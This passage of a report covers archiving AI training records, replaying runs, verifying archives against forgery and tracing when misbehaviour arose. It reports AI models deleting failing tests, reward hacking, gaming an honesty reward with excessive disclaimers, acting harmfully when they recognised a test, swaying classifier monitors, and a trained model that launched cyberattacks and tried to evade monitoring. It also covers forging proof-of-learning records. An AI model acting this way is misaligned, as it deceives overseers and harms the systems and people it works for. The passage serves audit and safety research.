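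In a test on 2,890 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face (existing models trained further for a particular purpose), removing duplicates reduced the collection from 44.9 TB to 40.1 TB. Storing the remaining models as differences between models made them 3.39 times smaller, or about 11.8 TB. The method is lossless. Programs that compress each model on its own saved only 22–37%, so most of the gain came from comparing models with each other.

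The result is a good guide for an archive of released versions and fine-tuned variants. It is much less informative about full checkpoints from one pretraining run, where nearly every tensor changes at every step and most of the file is optimizer state. A developer would have to measure the ratio on its own checkpoints before relying on it in a budget.

If a base is lost or damaged, every checkpoint stored as a difference from it is lost too. When someone deletes a base, the system of Lan and colleagues chooses a new one and rewrites the files that depended on the old one. This changes the compressed files but not the models in them, so a developer should compute the hashes for an audit from the uncompressed contents.

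#### Saving only the layers that changed

*LayerCheck* reports that saving everything at every step during further training of a 7-billion-parameter model produced 180,367 GB, while saving a layer only once it had changed enough produced 1,205 GB, about 150 times less. In tests on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, this method's files were up to 22.6 times smaller than those of LowDiff, an earlier system that records the gradients at each step.

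Almost all of this comes from saving less often. The program wrote 319 layers during the run, while full saves would have written 52,452. The same 1,205 GB would hold 11 complete checkpoints, one for about every 150 steps. The scattered layers are better for crash recovery, but an auditor would learn more from the 11 complete checkpoints because each contains the whole model at one step.

#### Dropping the optimizer state

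Keeping only the 16-bit weights cuts the five-year cost of a checkpoint from $840 to $120, but makes exact replay impossible. Full and weights-only checkpoints work well together, for example with a full checkpoint every ten hours and the weights alone every hour in between. The extra 2,156 sets of weights would cost about $259,000 over five years.

| Method | Measured reduction | Tested on | Lossless? | Exact replay afterwards? |
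|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences from a base (Peng and colleagues) | Up to 16 times, 16-bit weights only | GPT-2 Medium | Yes | Yes, if the optimizer state is also exact |
| 8-bit optimizer state (Peng and colleagues) | 2 times | GPT-2 Medium | No | No |
| Sharing tensors (Lan and colleagues) | 3.39 times | 2,890 fine-tuned models | Yes | Yes, if the original files allowed it |
| Changed layers only (*LayerCheck*) | Up to 22.6 times, compared with LowDiff | Models of 1 to 7 billion parameters | Each layer, but not the model at one step | No |
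| Weights only | 7 times, by arithmetic | Not applicable | The weights are; the rest is gone | No |

At deep-archive prices, there is little reason to use a lossy method on the full checkpoints. Halving their size would save $120,000 on a $100 million run, reducing the lowest total in the example from $410,000 to $290,000. But the lossy method would prevent exact replay, which was the reason for storing the optimizer state.

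### Rollouts, sandboxes and other records

Text takes far less space than checkpoints. A token, the word or word fragment that a model reads and writes, averages roughly four characters in English, so a trillion tokens of rollouts take about 4 TB. That is less than a third of the size of one full checkpoint, and storing it in deep archive for five years costs $240.

Ordinary compression would reduce this further. In *Investigating the Fundamental Limit*, Armstrong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that standard programs make natural language about three to four times smaller. They also used a language model to predict each next token and stored only the information needed to correct its predictions. This made *Alice in Wonderland* 20.5 times smaller, but the model had largely memorised the book. Recent news, which the model could not have seen, took 0.75 bits per character, making it about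 11 times smaller.

The method is a poor choice for an audit archive. It ran about 2,600 times slower than a standard compression program, and without a special rounding step, tiny differences between two graphics processors could make a file unreadable. It would also save little money, because a standard program already reduces the cost of storing the trillion tokens to about $80.

How the developer packs rollouts into files affects the cost more than how it compresses them. AWS adds 40 KB of billable data to every file in Deep Archive and charges 8 KB of that at the higher S3 Standard rate. If an average rollout has 20,000 tokens, a trillion tokens make 50 million rollouts of 80 KB each. Storing each rollout as a separate file would cost nearly four times as much as storing the text alone, and AWS also charges for each upload request. Bundling thousands of rollouts into each file avoids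 nearly all of these extra charges, but the developer then needs an index to find a particular rollout.

Sandboxes can be far larger than the text. If the developer saved a 2 GB disk image at the end of each of the 50 million rollouts, the images would fill 100 PB, almost as much as all the checkpoints taken every 19 minutes. But most of each image is the same operating system and starting files. Suppose the run used 10,000 different starting images and each rollout changed 1 MB of files on average. Storing each starting image once would take 20 TB, and storing the changed files would take 50 TB. These sizes are guesses, and an agent that downloads data or builds large programs would change much more. Storing shared files only once is still likely to save a lot of space.

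| Record | Volume | Deep archive, five years | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, settings, grader programs and change logs | A few GB | Less than $1 | What the developer changed, and when |
| Rollouts and separate rewards, one trillion tokens | About 4 TB | $240 | What the model did in training and what earned a reward |
| Weights from one step | 2 TB | $120 | New tests of the model at that step |
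| One full checkpoint | 14 TB | $840 | Replays and branch runs from that step |
| Sandbox starting images and changed files | 70 TB | $4,200 | What the agent's actions did to its surroundings |
| Pretraining text, 15 trillion tokens | About 60 TB | $3,600 | What the model read before a change |
| A full disk image for every rollout | 100 PB | $6 million | Little beyond the changed files |

Change logs and settings cost almost nothing to keep. Among the larger records, rollouts with their separate rewards give the most evidence per dollar. OpenAI's staff traced the goblin habit mainly through records of this kind. But these records cannot replace checkpoints, especially for a behaviour that began in pretraining.

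For $10,000 over five years, a developer could keep everything in the table except the full checkpoints and full disk images. This would include the weights from 16 steps, or about one set every six days. Adding the 244 full checkpoints would raise the cost to about $215,000.

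## Replaying a training run and proving that its archive is genuine

Repeating part of a training run from a saved checkpoint, with the same code and data, often produces slightly different weights. This limits how closely anyone can reconstruct the original model. It also makes a false record harder to detect, because an auditor has to accept small differences between the record and the replay.

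### Why a replay drifts from the original

Computers round after almost every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

A training step contains a vast number of sums, and a GPU divides each large one among many small processors. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that GPU types differ in the number and size of these processors, so kernels (the programs that carry out each operation) split the work differently. Memory delays can also change the order in which partial results arrive. The parallel layout affects the order of addition too. If a run resumes on a different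 number of GPUs, the training program adds up the gradients in different groups.

Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings. Repeated runs on the same type gave identical weights, but runs on different types did not.

Small differences grow because every step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues measured this in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). When they repeated its whole training run with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, the resulting model was about 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model would have been. When they replayed single steps, each from the original's stored weights, the figure was 0.1%.

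The drift may be smaller in other settings. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the GPU type altered a model's weights and outputs much less than changing the order of the examples did. Still, a replay that starts a few hours before the moment of interest is much more likely to come close to the original model than one that starts weeks earlier.

### What exact replay requires

A bitwise-identical replay reproduces every bit of the weights. The most direct way to get one is to use the same type and number of GPUs, in the same layout and with the same software, and to meet the conditions for exact resumption after a crash. This requires adding numbers in a fixed order, which can be slow. When Jia and colleagues switched on fixed-order operations for ResNet-20, the drift over the full run fell by about 40%, but training took much more computation and accuracy dropped by more than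 one percentage point. For the larger ResNet-50, the drift did not fall.

Srivastava and colleagues did get exact repeats on a single GPU type, using later software. Because results are mixed, a developer should run the same few hundred training steps twice on its own system and compare hashes of the weights before relying on exact replay.

The original type of GPU may no longer be available by the time of an investigation. Srivastava and colleagues therefore designed a method that lets an auditor replay the run on a different type. The trainer computes at a higher precision than the model needs, for example 64 bits instead of 32, and rounds the result of each operation. Rounding removes most of the differences between GPUs. But when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, one GPU may round up and another down. The trainer logs which way it rounded in these cases,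 and the auditor rounds the same way.

The method gave exact replays for every pairing of the three GPU types. The tests covered training ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) in full and fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 (117 million parameters). In an unoptimised prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The rounding log is too large for a frontier run. For GPT-2, it took at least 18 MB per 512-token step, or about 35 KB per token. At that rate, pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would produce more than 500 PB of logs, about five times the combined size of the checkpoints saved every 19 minutes in the earlier example. A larger model would need even more per token. The auditor used only about 20 to 25 of the logged values in each step, so the log could be far smaller if someone found a way to predict which values matter. Until then, a developer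 may find it cheaper to keep enough of the original machines working.

To repeat a reinforcement learning update exactly, an auditor also needs the stored rollouts, but repeating the update doesn't show that the model produced them. To test that, the auditor could load the checkpoint that supposedly generated a rollout and calculate the probability it assigns to the stored text.

### Committing to the archive and checking samples

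An auditor can use short replays to test whether a developer's archive is genuine. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, describes a basic version for BSI, Germany's federal agency for information security. It works as follows:

1. During training, the developer computes a hash of each checkpoint and of the list of examples that led to the next one.
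2. The developer joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash, the root, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree.
3. The developer signs the root and publishes it with a date. The root is a commitment to the whole archive. Changing a single bit of any checkpoint would change the root, but nobody can work out the weights from it.
4. An auditor then picks segments of the run at random. Each segment is the stretch of training between two consecutive checkpoints.
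5. For each chosen segment, the developer hands over both checkpoints, the examples and the hashes that connect them to the root. The auditor checks the hashes, repeats the training from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.

The hash tree lets an auditor check one checkpoint without receiving the others. In an archive of 244 checkpoints, eight 32-byte hashes are enough to connect any checkpoint to the root. The auditor has to choose the segments after the developer publishes the root, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could falsify everything else.

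Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, and a false segment always fails the check. One random pick misses the false segments with probability 1 − f, and k picks all miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

The cost of reaching a 95% chance of detection depends on segment length. If the developer saves every 19 minutes for 100 days, the run has about 7,600 segments, and 300 of them make up 4% of the training. With saves every 9.8 hours, repeating 4% of the training covers only ten segments, and the chance of catching the same 1% falls to about 10%. Verification therefore works best with closely spaced checkpoints. On a $100 million run, repeating 4% of the training costs about $4 million, nearly ten times the $410,000 budgeted for storage and expected replays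 in the earlier example.

Random checks are weak against a developer who needs to falsify only one segment. The chance of catching that segment equals the share of the run that the auditor repeats, or 4% in this example. Berghoff adds that one false segment can hide a great deal, since the developer might record a normal number of steps when the real segment contained many more, all on harmful data. An auditor could look for segments with unusually large weight changes, but a developer could falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to spread out the change.

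### How a false record can pass

When replay is inexact, the auditor has to set a tolerance and accept any result within that distance of the stored checkpoint. Proof-of-learning, a scheme by Jia and colleagues, works this way. They designed it partly for ownership disputes, in which a thief has a copy of a finished model and claims to have trained it. The true owner can present checkpoints from the training run, and the verifier repeats the segments in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues argued that a thief could not forge such a record with less work than honest training takes.

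*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) soon demonstrated a forgery that needs much less computation. It adapts a technique for fooling image classifiers, in which an attacker searches for small changes to an input that produce the wanted result. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents forgeries that need even less computation and work under different settings of the check. It also argues that nobody can prove a scheme of this kind secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. The tolerance is part of the weakness. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the check reduces a whole set of weights to a single distance, so several different checkpoints can pass.

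In an audit, the possible forger is the developer, which is better placed than a thief because it has the real checkpoints and data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, studies how governments could enforce rules on large training runs, and assumes such a developer might spend more on the forgery than on the original run. He leaves a provably secure defence as an open problem. As a partial defence, the developer can commit to its settings and the order of its examples before training starts, so that it can't choose them later to fit a false result. Shavit notes that this is hard to extend to reinforcement learning, where the examples don't exist before training starts. A developer could instead publish a hash of each batch of rollouts as soon as the model has produced it.

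If replay were exact, the auditor could compare hashes and would not need a tolerance. Cryptographic proofs could avoid replay, but they are far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a model with 10 million parameters.

### What newer schemes add

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTune, a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to see. The customer supplies the data and settings, but the company might skip steps, alter the data or plant a backdoor. AFTune divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. The company sends the customer hashes of the values at the edges of every block. Later, the customer picks blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment reruns them. A trusted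 execution environment is a protected area of a processor where a program can run without interference from the machine's owner. It returns only the result of the check, so the customer never receives the weights.

For a model with 14 billion parameters, AFTune increased training time by 11% to 28% and stored 179 to 304 GB for 2,048 training examples. At the lower rate, a million examples would need about 87 TB. The system can save space by storing checkpoints less often and recomputing the ones in between. But a recomputed checkpoint must match its original hash, so this works only if the replay is bitwise identical. AFTune stores checkpoints more often for layers that can't be replayed this exactly.

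Jin and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide changes within the tolerance. When they checked a model's answers at 16-bit precision, honest errors were large enough to conceal some attacks, so they recommend at least 32 bits for such checks. In fine-tuning, an attacker had to make changes far larger than the honest errors to tamper with the weights successfully, even at 16 bits. A tolerance can therefore be useful when segments are short and the auditor knows how large honest errors normally are.

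*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) addresses scientists who submit a false or altered training run. After each epoch, or full pass through the data, the scientist publishes a new Merkle root, and a random draw then picks the segments that the verifier will repeat. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

In their tests, the verifier reran ten segments of each run. When a tenth of a run was fake, 31% to 49% of runs passed, depending on the type of model. The formula predicts at most 35%, and most of the excess came from chance in which segments the verifier drew. One run passed because its tolerance was so loose that the error stayed within the limit even though the verifier drew a segment in which only the first 35 of 50 steps were real. When half of a run was fake, none passed.

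Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fake runs from training statistics alone, such as the size of each gradient. Their detectors did little better than chance because the forger had copied the statistics from real training. An archive that holds only training logs could be forged the same way.

| Scheme | Who might cheat | What the trainer stores | Added cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
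| Jia and colleagues | A thief claiming a model, or a worker in shared training | A checkpoint about once per epoch | Little in training; the verifier repeats some segments | ResNet-50 |
| Shavit | A company or state breaking a rule on training | Checkpoints, data and settings for every run | Not measured | None; a design only |
| Srivastava and colleagues | A company that trains models for customers | 18 to 105 MB of rounding logs per step | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long; the auditor repeats the run | 117 million parameters |
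| Jin and colleagues | A cloud company that fine-tunes and runs models | 179 to 304 GB per 2,048 examples for the largest model | 11% to 28% more training time for the largest model | 14 billion parameters |
| Nguyen and colleagues | A scientist submitting a run | One epoch of checkpoints, plus the drawn segments | Verification costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as retraining | 500,000 parameters |

All of these tests are much smaller than a frontier run. A trillion-parameter model is about 70 times as large as the biggest model in the AFTune tests and two million times as large as the biggest in SciCheck. AFTune's measurements also cover fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, whereas pretraining uses trillions of tokens. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. A developer would need to run its own trials to learn how much compute verification takes on thousands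 of GPUs and how large a tolerance it needs.

### When verification destroys evidence

SciCheck's deletion rule saves space because a verifier needs only the drawn segments, but an investigator a year later may need any part of the run. If a developer applied the rule to a 100-day run and drew ten segments, the longest gap between them would average 27 days. A change in behaviour could begin and spread within that gap, and the archive would hold only hashes for it. An investigator who found a copy of a checkpoint could use its hash to confirm that it is genuine, but could not test the model with the hash alone.

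Drawing 300 segments would reduce the average longest gap to about two days. But a random draw could still miss checkpoints that the developer has good reason to keep, such as those just before and after a change of grader.

The developer can serve both purposes by hashing every checkpoint but, after verification, keeping only an evenly spaced set, at the spacing the earlier cost calculation suggests. It would keep the drawn segments as well. If the developer can also replay training exactly, it could recreate a deleted checkpoint from the nearest earlier one and show that the hash matches the published commitment. This would extend AFTune's use of sparse checkpoints to a long-term archive. Recreating checkpoints would fail if the original hardware or software were no longer available, so the developer should keep important checkpoints in full.

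### What a hash cannot show

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since the developer published the commitment. If the developer publishes the commitment only after an incident, the files could already be false. Publishing a root at regular intervals during training, as SciCheck requires, gives the developer much less time to alter them.

The hash also doesn't show what the file contains. A developer could commit to a file of zeros, or to the checkpoints of a harmless run while releasing a model from a different run. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck as described would not catch the second of these. They propose checking that each segment ends with the weights from which the next one starts, and that the last segment ends with the submitted model, which requires only comparing hashes. Even a complete and genuine chain would not show that the training data were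 safe. As Berghoff stresses, verification establishes which data the developer used, and someone still has to look for harmful examples in them.

It is harder to show that nothing is missing. A developer might leave a failed branch of the run, or an entire second model, out of the tree. Shavit accepts that publishing hashes of its training records would not prove that a company had trained nothing else. He therefore proposes that software built into each chip interrupt it at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy where the developer can't change it. The developer would then have to produce a training record that explains each hash.

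Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of the chips. Shavit calculates that if an owner of 100,000 chips carried out a training run of about 10^26 operations, inspecting 60 chips a year would give a 90% chance of finding evidence within 30 days of the run's end. This assumes that inspectors know about every chip, that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, and that the logging software is secure, but many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

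An auditor may also want to know whether the developer still has the files. With a proof of retention, the developer can show this without handing over a full copy. The auditor picks random pieces of the archive, and the developer returns them with the hashes that connect them to the root. A developer that has kept only the hashes can't produce the pieces. In more elaborate versions, the developer sends a short mathematical proof instead of the pieces, so outsiders can check that a company is keeping its promise to preserve a model without seeing any of the weights.

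The detection formula applies here too. If 1% of the pieces are missing, 300 random requests will reveal the loss about 95% of the time, however large the archive is. Retrieving 300 pieces of 1 GB each from AWS's deep archive at the slower speed would cost about 75 cents. If one of 244 checkpoints is missing, one round of 300 requests has a 71% chance of revealing it, and two rounds have more than a 90% chance.

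A developer that archived zeros and kept them intact would pass all of these checks. An auditor therefore has to certify the archive before the first proof of retention. The auditor loads the released model's checkpoint, compares its outputs with those of the model that customers use, follows the chain of hashes back through the run and replays a random sample of segments. The auditor can then sign a statement that links the published root to that model. Later proofs of retention can rely on this statement, so nobody has to repeat the replays.

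## Finding when and why a behaviour arose in training

Suppose the coding model that learned to delete failing tests had trained for 100 days, and its developer had kept 244 full checkpoints, one every 9.8 hours. An investigator could trace the habit in five steps:

1. Write a test for the behaviour, such as a set of programming tasks in which deleting a test file is the easiest way to pass, with a rule for what counts as deletion.
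2. Run it on a few stored checkpoints, using the same harness and settings each time.
3. Test more checkpoints between the last one without the behaviour and the first one with it, until the two are neighbours.
4. Read the rollouts, rewards, training data and change logs from that interval and form a hypothesis about the cause.
5. Start a branch run from the earlier of the two checkpoints, leave out the suspected cause, and compare the result with a second run that keeps it.

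The first three steps need only the weights, but the fifth needs a complete checkpoint and is the only one that directly tests what caused the behaviour.

### Testing stored checkpoints

A program can count deleted files, but identifying some behaviours requires an investigator to establish whether the model acted with bad intent.

The paper *Model Incrimination* describes a two-step method for this problem. The investigator first reads the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then changes the environment to see whether the behaviour changes as expected under each motive. Investigators have no known answer to check their conclusion against, so they rely on several independent experiments agreeing.

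A rare behaviour takes many attempts to detect. If a model deletes tests in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing no deletions is 37% in 100 attempts and 5% in 300. About 1,100 attempts at each checkpoint give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

If the behaviour only increases during training, the investigator can find its start by bisection, which means testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half that cannot contain the start, and repeating. Each test halves the candidates, so eight tests are enough for 244 checkpoints, since 2⁸ = 256. If the behaviour first appears at checkpoint 98, around day 40, the investigator would test checkpoints 122, 61, 91, 106, 98, 94, 96 and 97. If weights were also saved every hour between checkpoints, up to four more tests would narrow the start to within an hour.

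Bisection can miss the first appearance of a behaviour that comes and goes. Suppose the model deletes tests from day 10 to day 20, stops when engineers change a grader, and starts again on day 60. The first test, on the checkpoint from day 50, finds nothing, so the investigator discards the first half of the run and never sees the earlier episode. Testing every tenth checkpoint first would catch that episode and take 24 tests, although an episode shorter than four days could still fall between two tests.

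A wrong result also sends the search into the wrong half of the remaining checkpoints. If each test has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in eight tests is 34%. Testing every checkpoint may be simpler. At the 20,000 tokens per attempt assumed earlier, 1,100 attempts at each of the 244 checkpoints would generate about 5.4 billion tokens, roughly half a percent of the trillion tokens of rollouts in the earlier example.

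More attempts don't help if the model recognises the test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. Its staff simulated the same kind of situation. Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model seemed to believe, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way.

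A rise in harmful behaviour in simulated tests between two checkpoints could mean that the model had become more willing to do harm or better at recognising a simulation. An investigator should record how often the model at each checkpoint describes the task as a test, and compare the results with stored transcripts of real work.

### What checkpoint studies have found

Researchers developed much of this method on public models. In 2023, the non-profit research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 models with up to 12 billion parameters and 154 checkpoints each. EleutherAI trained all the models on text in the same known order, so anyone can look up which text was used between two checkpoints. The LLM360 project published 360 checkpoints of its Amber model with the matching training data, and Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models.

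The Pythia team also used checkpoints for branch runs. It resumed training from a point near the end, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and measured how the change affected gender stereotypes in the finished models.

Newer work applies checkpoint testing to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task as intended. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks a warning signal called PRIME during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. For every saved checkpoint, the researchers computed the signal on a fixed set of coding problems. They then tested the same checkpoint with non-coding questions that Betley and colleagues devised in 2025 to detect emergent misalignment, which is bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects.

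The signal explained 77% of the variation in misalignment between checkpoints. Both rose during training, so they could correlate this strongly without being connected. The timing is better evidence of a connection, because the signal started to climb about 45 steps before the wider misalignment and about 40 steps before the hacking on coding tasks. But a third factor could make all three rise at different speeds, and only an intervention would rule that out.

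The result also shows how closely spaced checkpoints may need to be. OLMo-core saves one permanent checkpoint every 250 steps by default, so the chance that a checkpoint falls inside a given 45-step gap is only 18%. Otherwise, both changes would first appear at the same checkpoint, and an investigator could not tell which came first.

Investigators can test the grader as well as the model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a method called Evaluator Stress Tests, which changes the formatting of a model's outputs, separately makes their content worse, and measures how the grader's score responds to each change. Comparing the responses flags checkpoints at which the score rose because the model was gaming the grader. An investigator with the original grader could run the same kind of test on stored rollouts months later.

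### Reading the rollouts from the interval

If the 50 million rollouts in the earlier example were spread evenly over the run, each interval between checkpoints would contain about 205,000. No team can read that many, so investigators use a classifier, often a language model with written instructions, to label the rollouts that show the behaviour. They can then count the labelled rollouts in each environment and check whether they scored higher than other rollouts on the same task.

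Investigators need both the original and the corrected scores from training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes regular audits of rollouts during training. When a grader confirms that a rollout was a hack, the system sets its reward to zero before comparing it with the others in its group. Investigators who had only the original scores could wrongly conclude that training had reinforced these hacks, but they would need those scores to see how the model had fooled the first grader. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout the final runs, though any that the audits missed kept their rewards.

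Classifiers can also be misled by the text they classify. METR used language models to help analyse the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calling that analysis "very credulous", because the agents' reasoning often swayed it. Investigators should therefore have people check a sample of the labels, including those for rollouts that the classifier labelled harmless.

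Reading rollouts can also weaken a hypothesis. Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, the tendency to read evidence in whatever way justifies continuing a task. It found examples in reinforcement learning rollouts, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward the habit. The habit could still have come from pretraining or an earlier stage of fine-tuning. Although Anthropic found no single root cause, adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

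### Tracing an output to training examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a model's behaviour. One common tool, the influence function, estimates what would change if the developer removed an example and trained the model again. The score for example i is

influence(i) = ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the example's gradient, or how its loss changes as each parameter changes. The investigator chooses a measurement f, such as the loss on a particular harmful answer, and ∇f is its gradient. H describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the parameters can move without raising that loss much. Removing an example whose score is far from zero should noticeably change the measurement.

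The example gradients are the same for every behaviour an investigator asks about, so it makes sense to compute them once and store them. But a full gradient has one number for every parameter, which takes 62.4 GB per example for a model with 32 billion parameters. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) reduce this to about 115.6 KB, which is about 540,000 times smaller.

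The method first projects each gradient onto a smaller set of directions, chosen with an approximation of H. It then uses the training gradients to find the 2,048 most informative directions for each part of the model. Finally, it stores only the one-bit sign of each number and one scaling factor for each part.

The compressed gradients for a million examples would take up about 116 GB. The matrices that define the directions would add roughly 480 GB, regardless of the number of examples. Storing both for five years at the deep-archive price used earlier would cost about $36, compared with $3.7 million for the full gradients. At the measured 0.247 seconds per example, one current graphics processor could prepare the million examples in just under three days.

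The method's accuracy is less certain for large models. Heo and colleagues compared its estimates with actual retraining only on GPT-2, where it predicted the outcomes better than competing compression methods that used 16 times as much storage. Retraining models with 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they checked whether the compressed scores ranked examples in the same order as uncompressed influence estimates. On GPT-2, closer agreement between the rankings came with better predictions of retraining, but that is indirect evidence of the method's accuracy on a model hundreds of times larger.

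The training examples are essential, but storing the gradients is optional because a developer who has the weights and examples can compute them later. Attribution scores apply to one set of weights, so they can suggest which examples mattered to the finished model but not when it learned from them. The larger tests covered supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. For reinforcement learning, the calculation would also have to include the rewards. Attribution is most useful for making a short list of suspect examples to remove in a branch run.

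### Testing the cause with a branch run

A branch run needs a control, which is a second run from the same checkpoint with nothing removed. Without one, an investigator could mistake the effects of inexact replay for the effect of the removal.

| Control run | Run without the suspected cause | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour does not appear | The suspected cause contributed |
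| Behaviour appears | Behaviour appears | Something else is enough to produce it |
| Behaviour does not appear | Behaviour does not appear | The original depended on chance or on something missing from the archive |
| Behaviour does not appear | Behaviour appears | Chance, or the removed material had been holding the behaviour back |

One pair of runs is weak evidence, because a behaviour may appear in some runs and not others by chance. Suppose the investigator makes three control runs and three without the suspected cause, and the behaviour appears in all three controls and none of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, so if removing the suspected cause made no difference, the chance that the three runs with the behaviour would be the three controls is one in 20.

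On the $100 million run, repeating one 9.8-hour interval costs about $410,000, so six repeats would cost about $2.5 million. If the behaviour takes several intervals to develop, the cost rises in proportion. Repeating the whole run without the suspected cause would cost $100 million each time.

The two runs should also differ in only one respect. After tracing the goblin habit, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creature words and also filtered those words out of its training data. Making both changes is a sensible way to repair a model, but if the next model dropped the habit, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

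Researchers can also test a suspected cause by adding it to the training of a model that lacks the behaviour. Anthropic did this by training a model on 80 of its own reinforcement learning environments. Models had exploited some of them in real training runs, and reviewers had found that the others could be exploited. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* calls the resulting model Hacker-Opus. In simulations, the model launched unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, but the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of sabotaging research.

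In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, Hacker-Opus attacked in 38% of runs. Anthropic also tested eight production models, including the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers had turned into Hacker-Opus, and none of them attacked.

The Hacker-Opus experiment is good evidence that hackable environments can produce such behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they caused the real incidents. Hacker-Opus trained on a concentrated set of faulty environments, while production training mixes many kinds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) offers only the hypothesis that flaws in training contributed to the incidents. The experiment also required access to the faulty environments. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only once they were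 fixed. A developer that overwrites the old versions during such a repair can no longer test what models learned from them.

### Rolling back a run or a released model

A developer that finds a fault during training can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue from there. When Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model described in 2022, the loss jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. Engineers restarted from roughly 100 steps before each jump and skipped a few hundred batches of data, and the jump did not recur. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, the loss did not jump either, so the jumps depended on the state of the model as well as the data.

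Anthropic has also returned to an earlier checkpoint to undo a change in behaviour. In February 2026, its staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had learned the habit in environments whose prompts did mention one. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments.

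Withdrawing a released model can protect users quickly, but it doesn't change the training process that produced the model. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced an update to GPT-4o with the previous version within days, after users found the new one excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably combined to cause the problem. Separating their effects would require training several versions, each with one change removed.

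| Rollback | What it repairs | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, after a jump in loss | The stability of the run | The checkpoint before the jump and the skipped batches |
| Claude Mythos Preview, after reward hacking | The model in training, if the changed environments no longer teach the habit | The abandoned three days of checkpoints and rollouts, and the old environments |
| GPT-4o, after complaints from users | What users receive | The withdrawn weights, records of live use, and the training records for the update |

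When a developer restarts a run from an earlier checkpoint to remove faulty environments, the discarded part of the run is often the best evidence of the fault. Comparing it with the resumed run shows what happened with and without those environments, which can replace part of an expensive experiment. If the developer changed several environments at once, the comparison cannot show which one mattered. The developer should exempt the discarded checkpoints from deletion before restarting.

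### METR's framework for investigations

In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log cases in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least review those investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the first set of questions concerns the behaviour itself: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. Investigators would also ask whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

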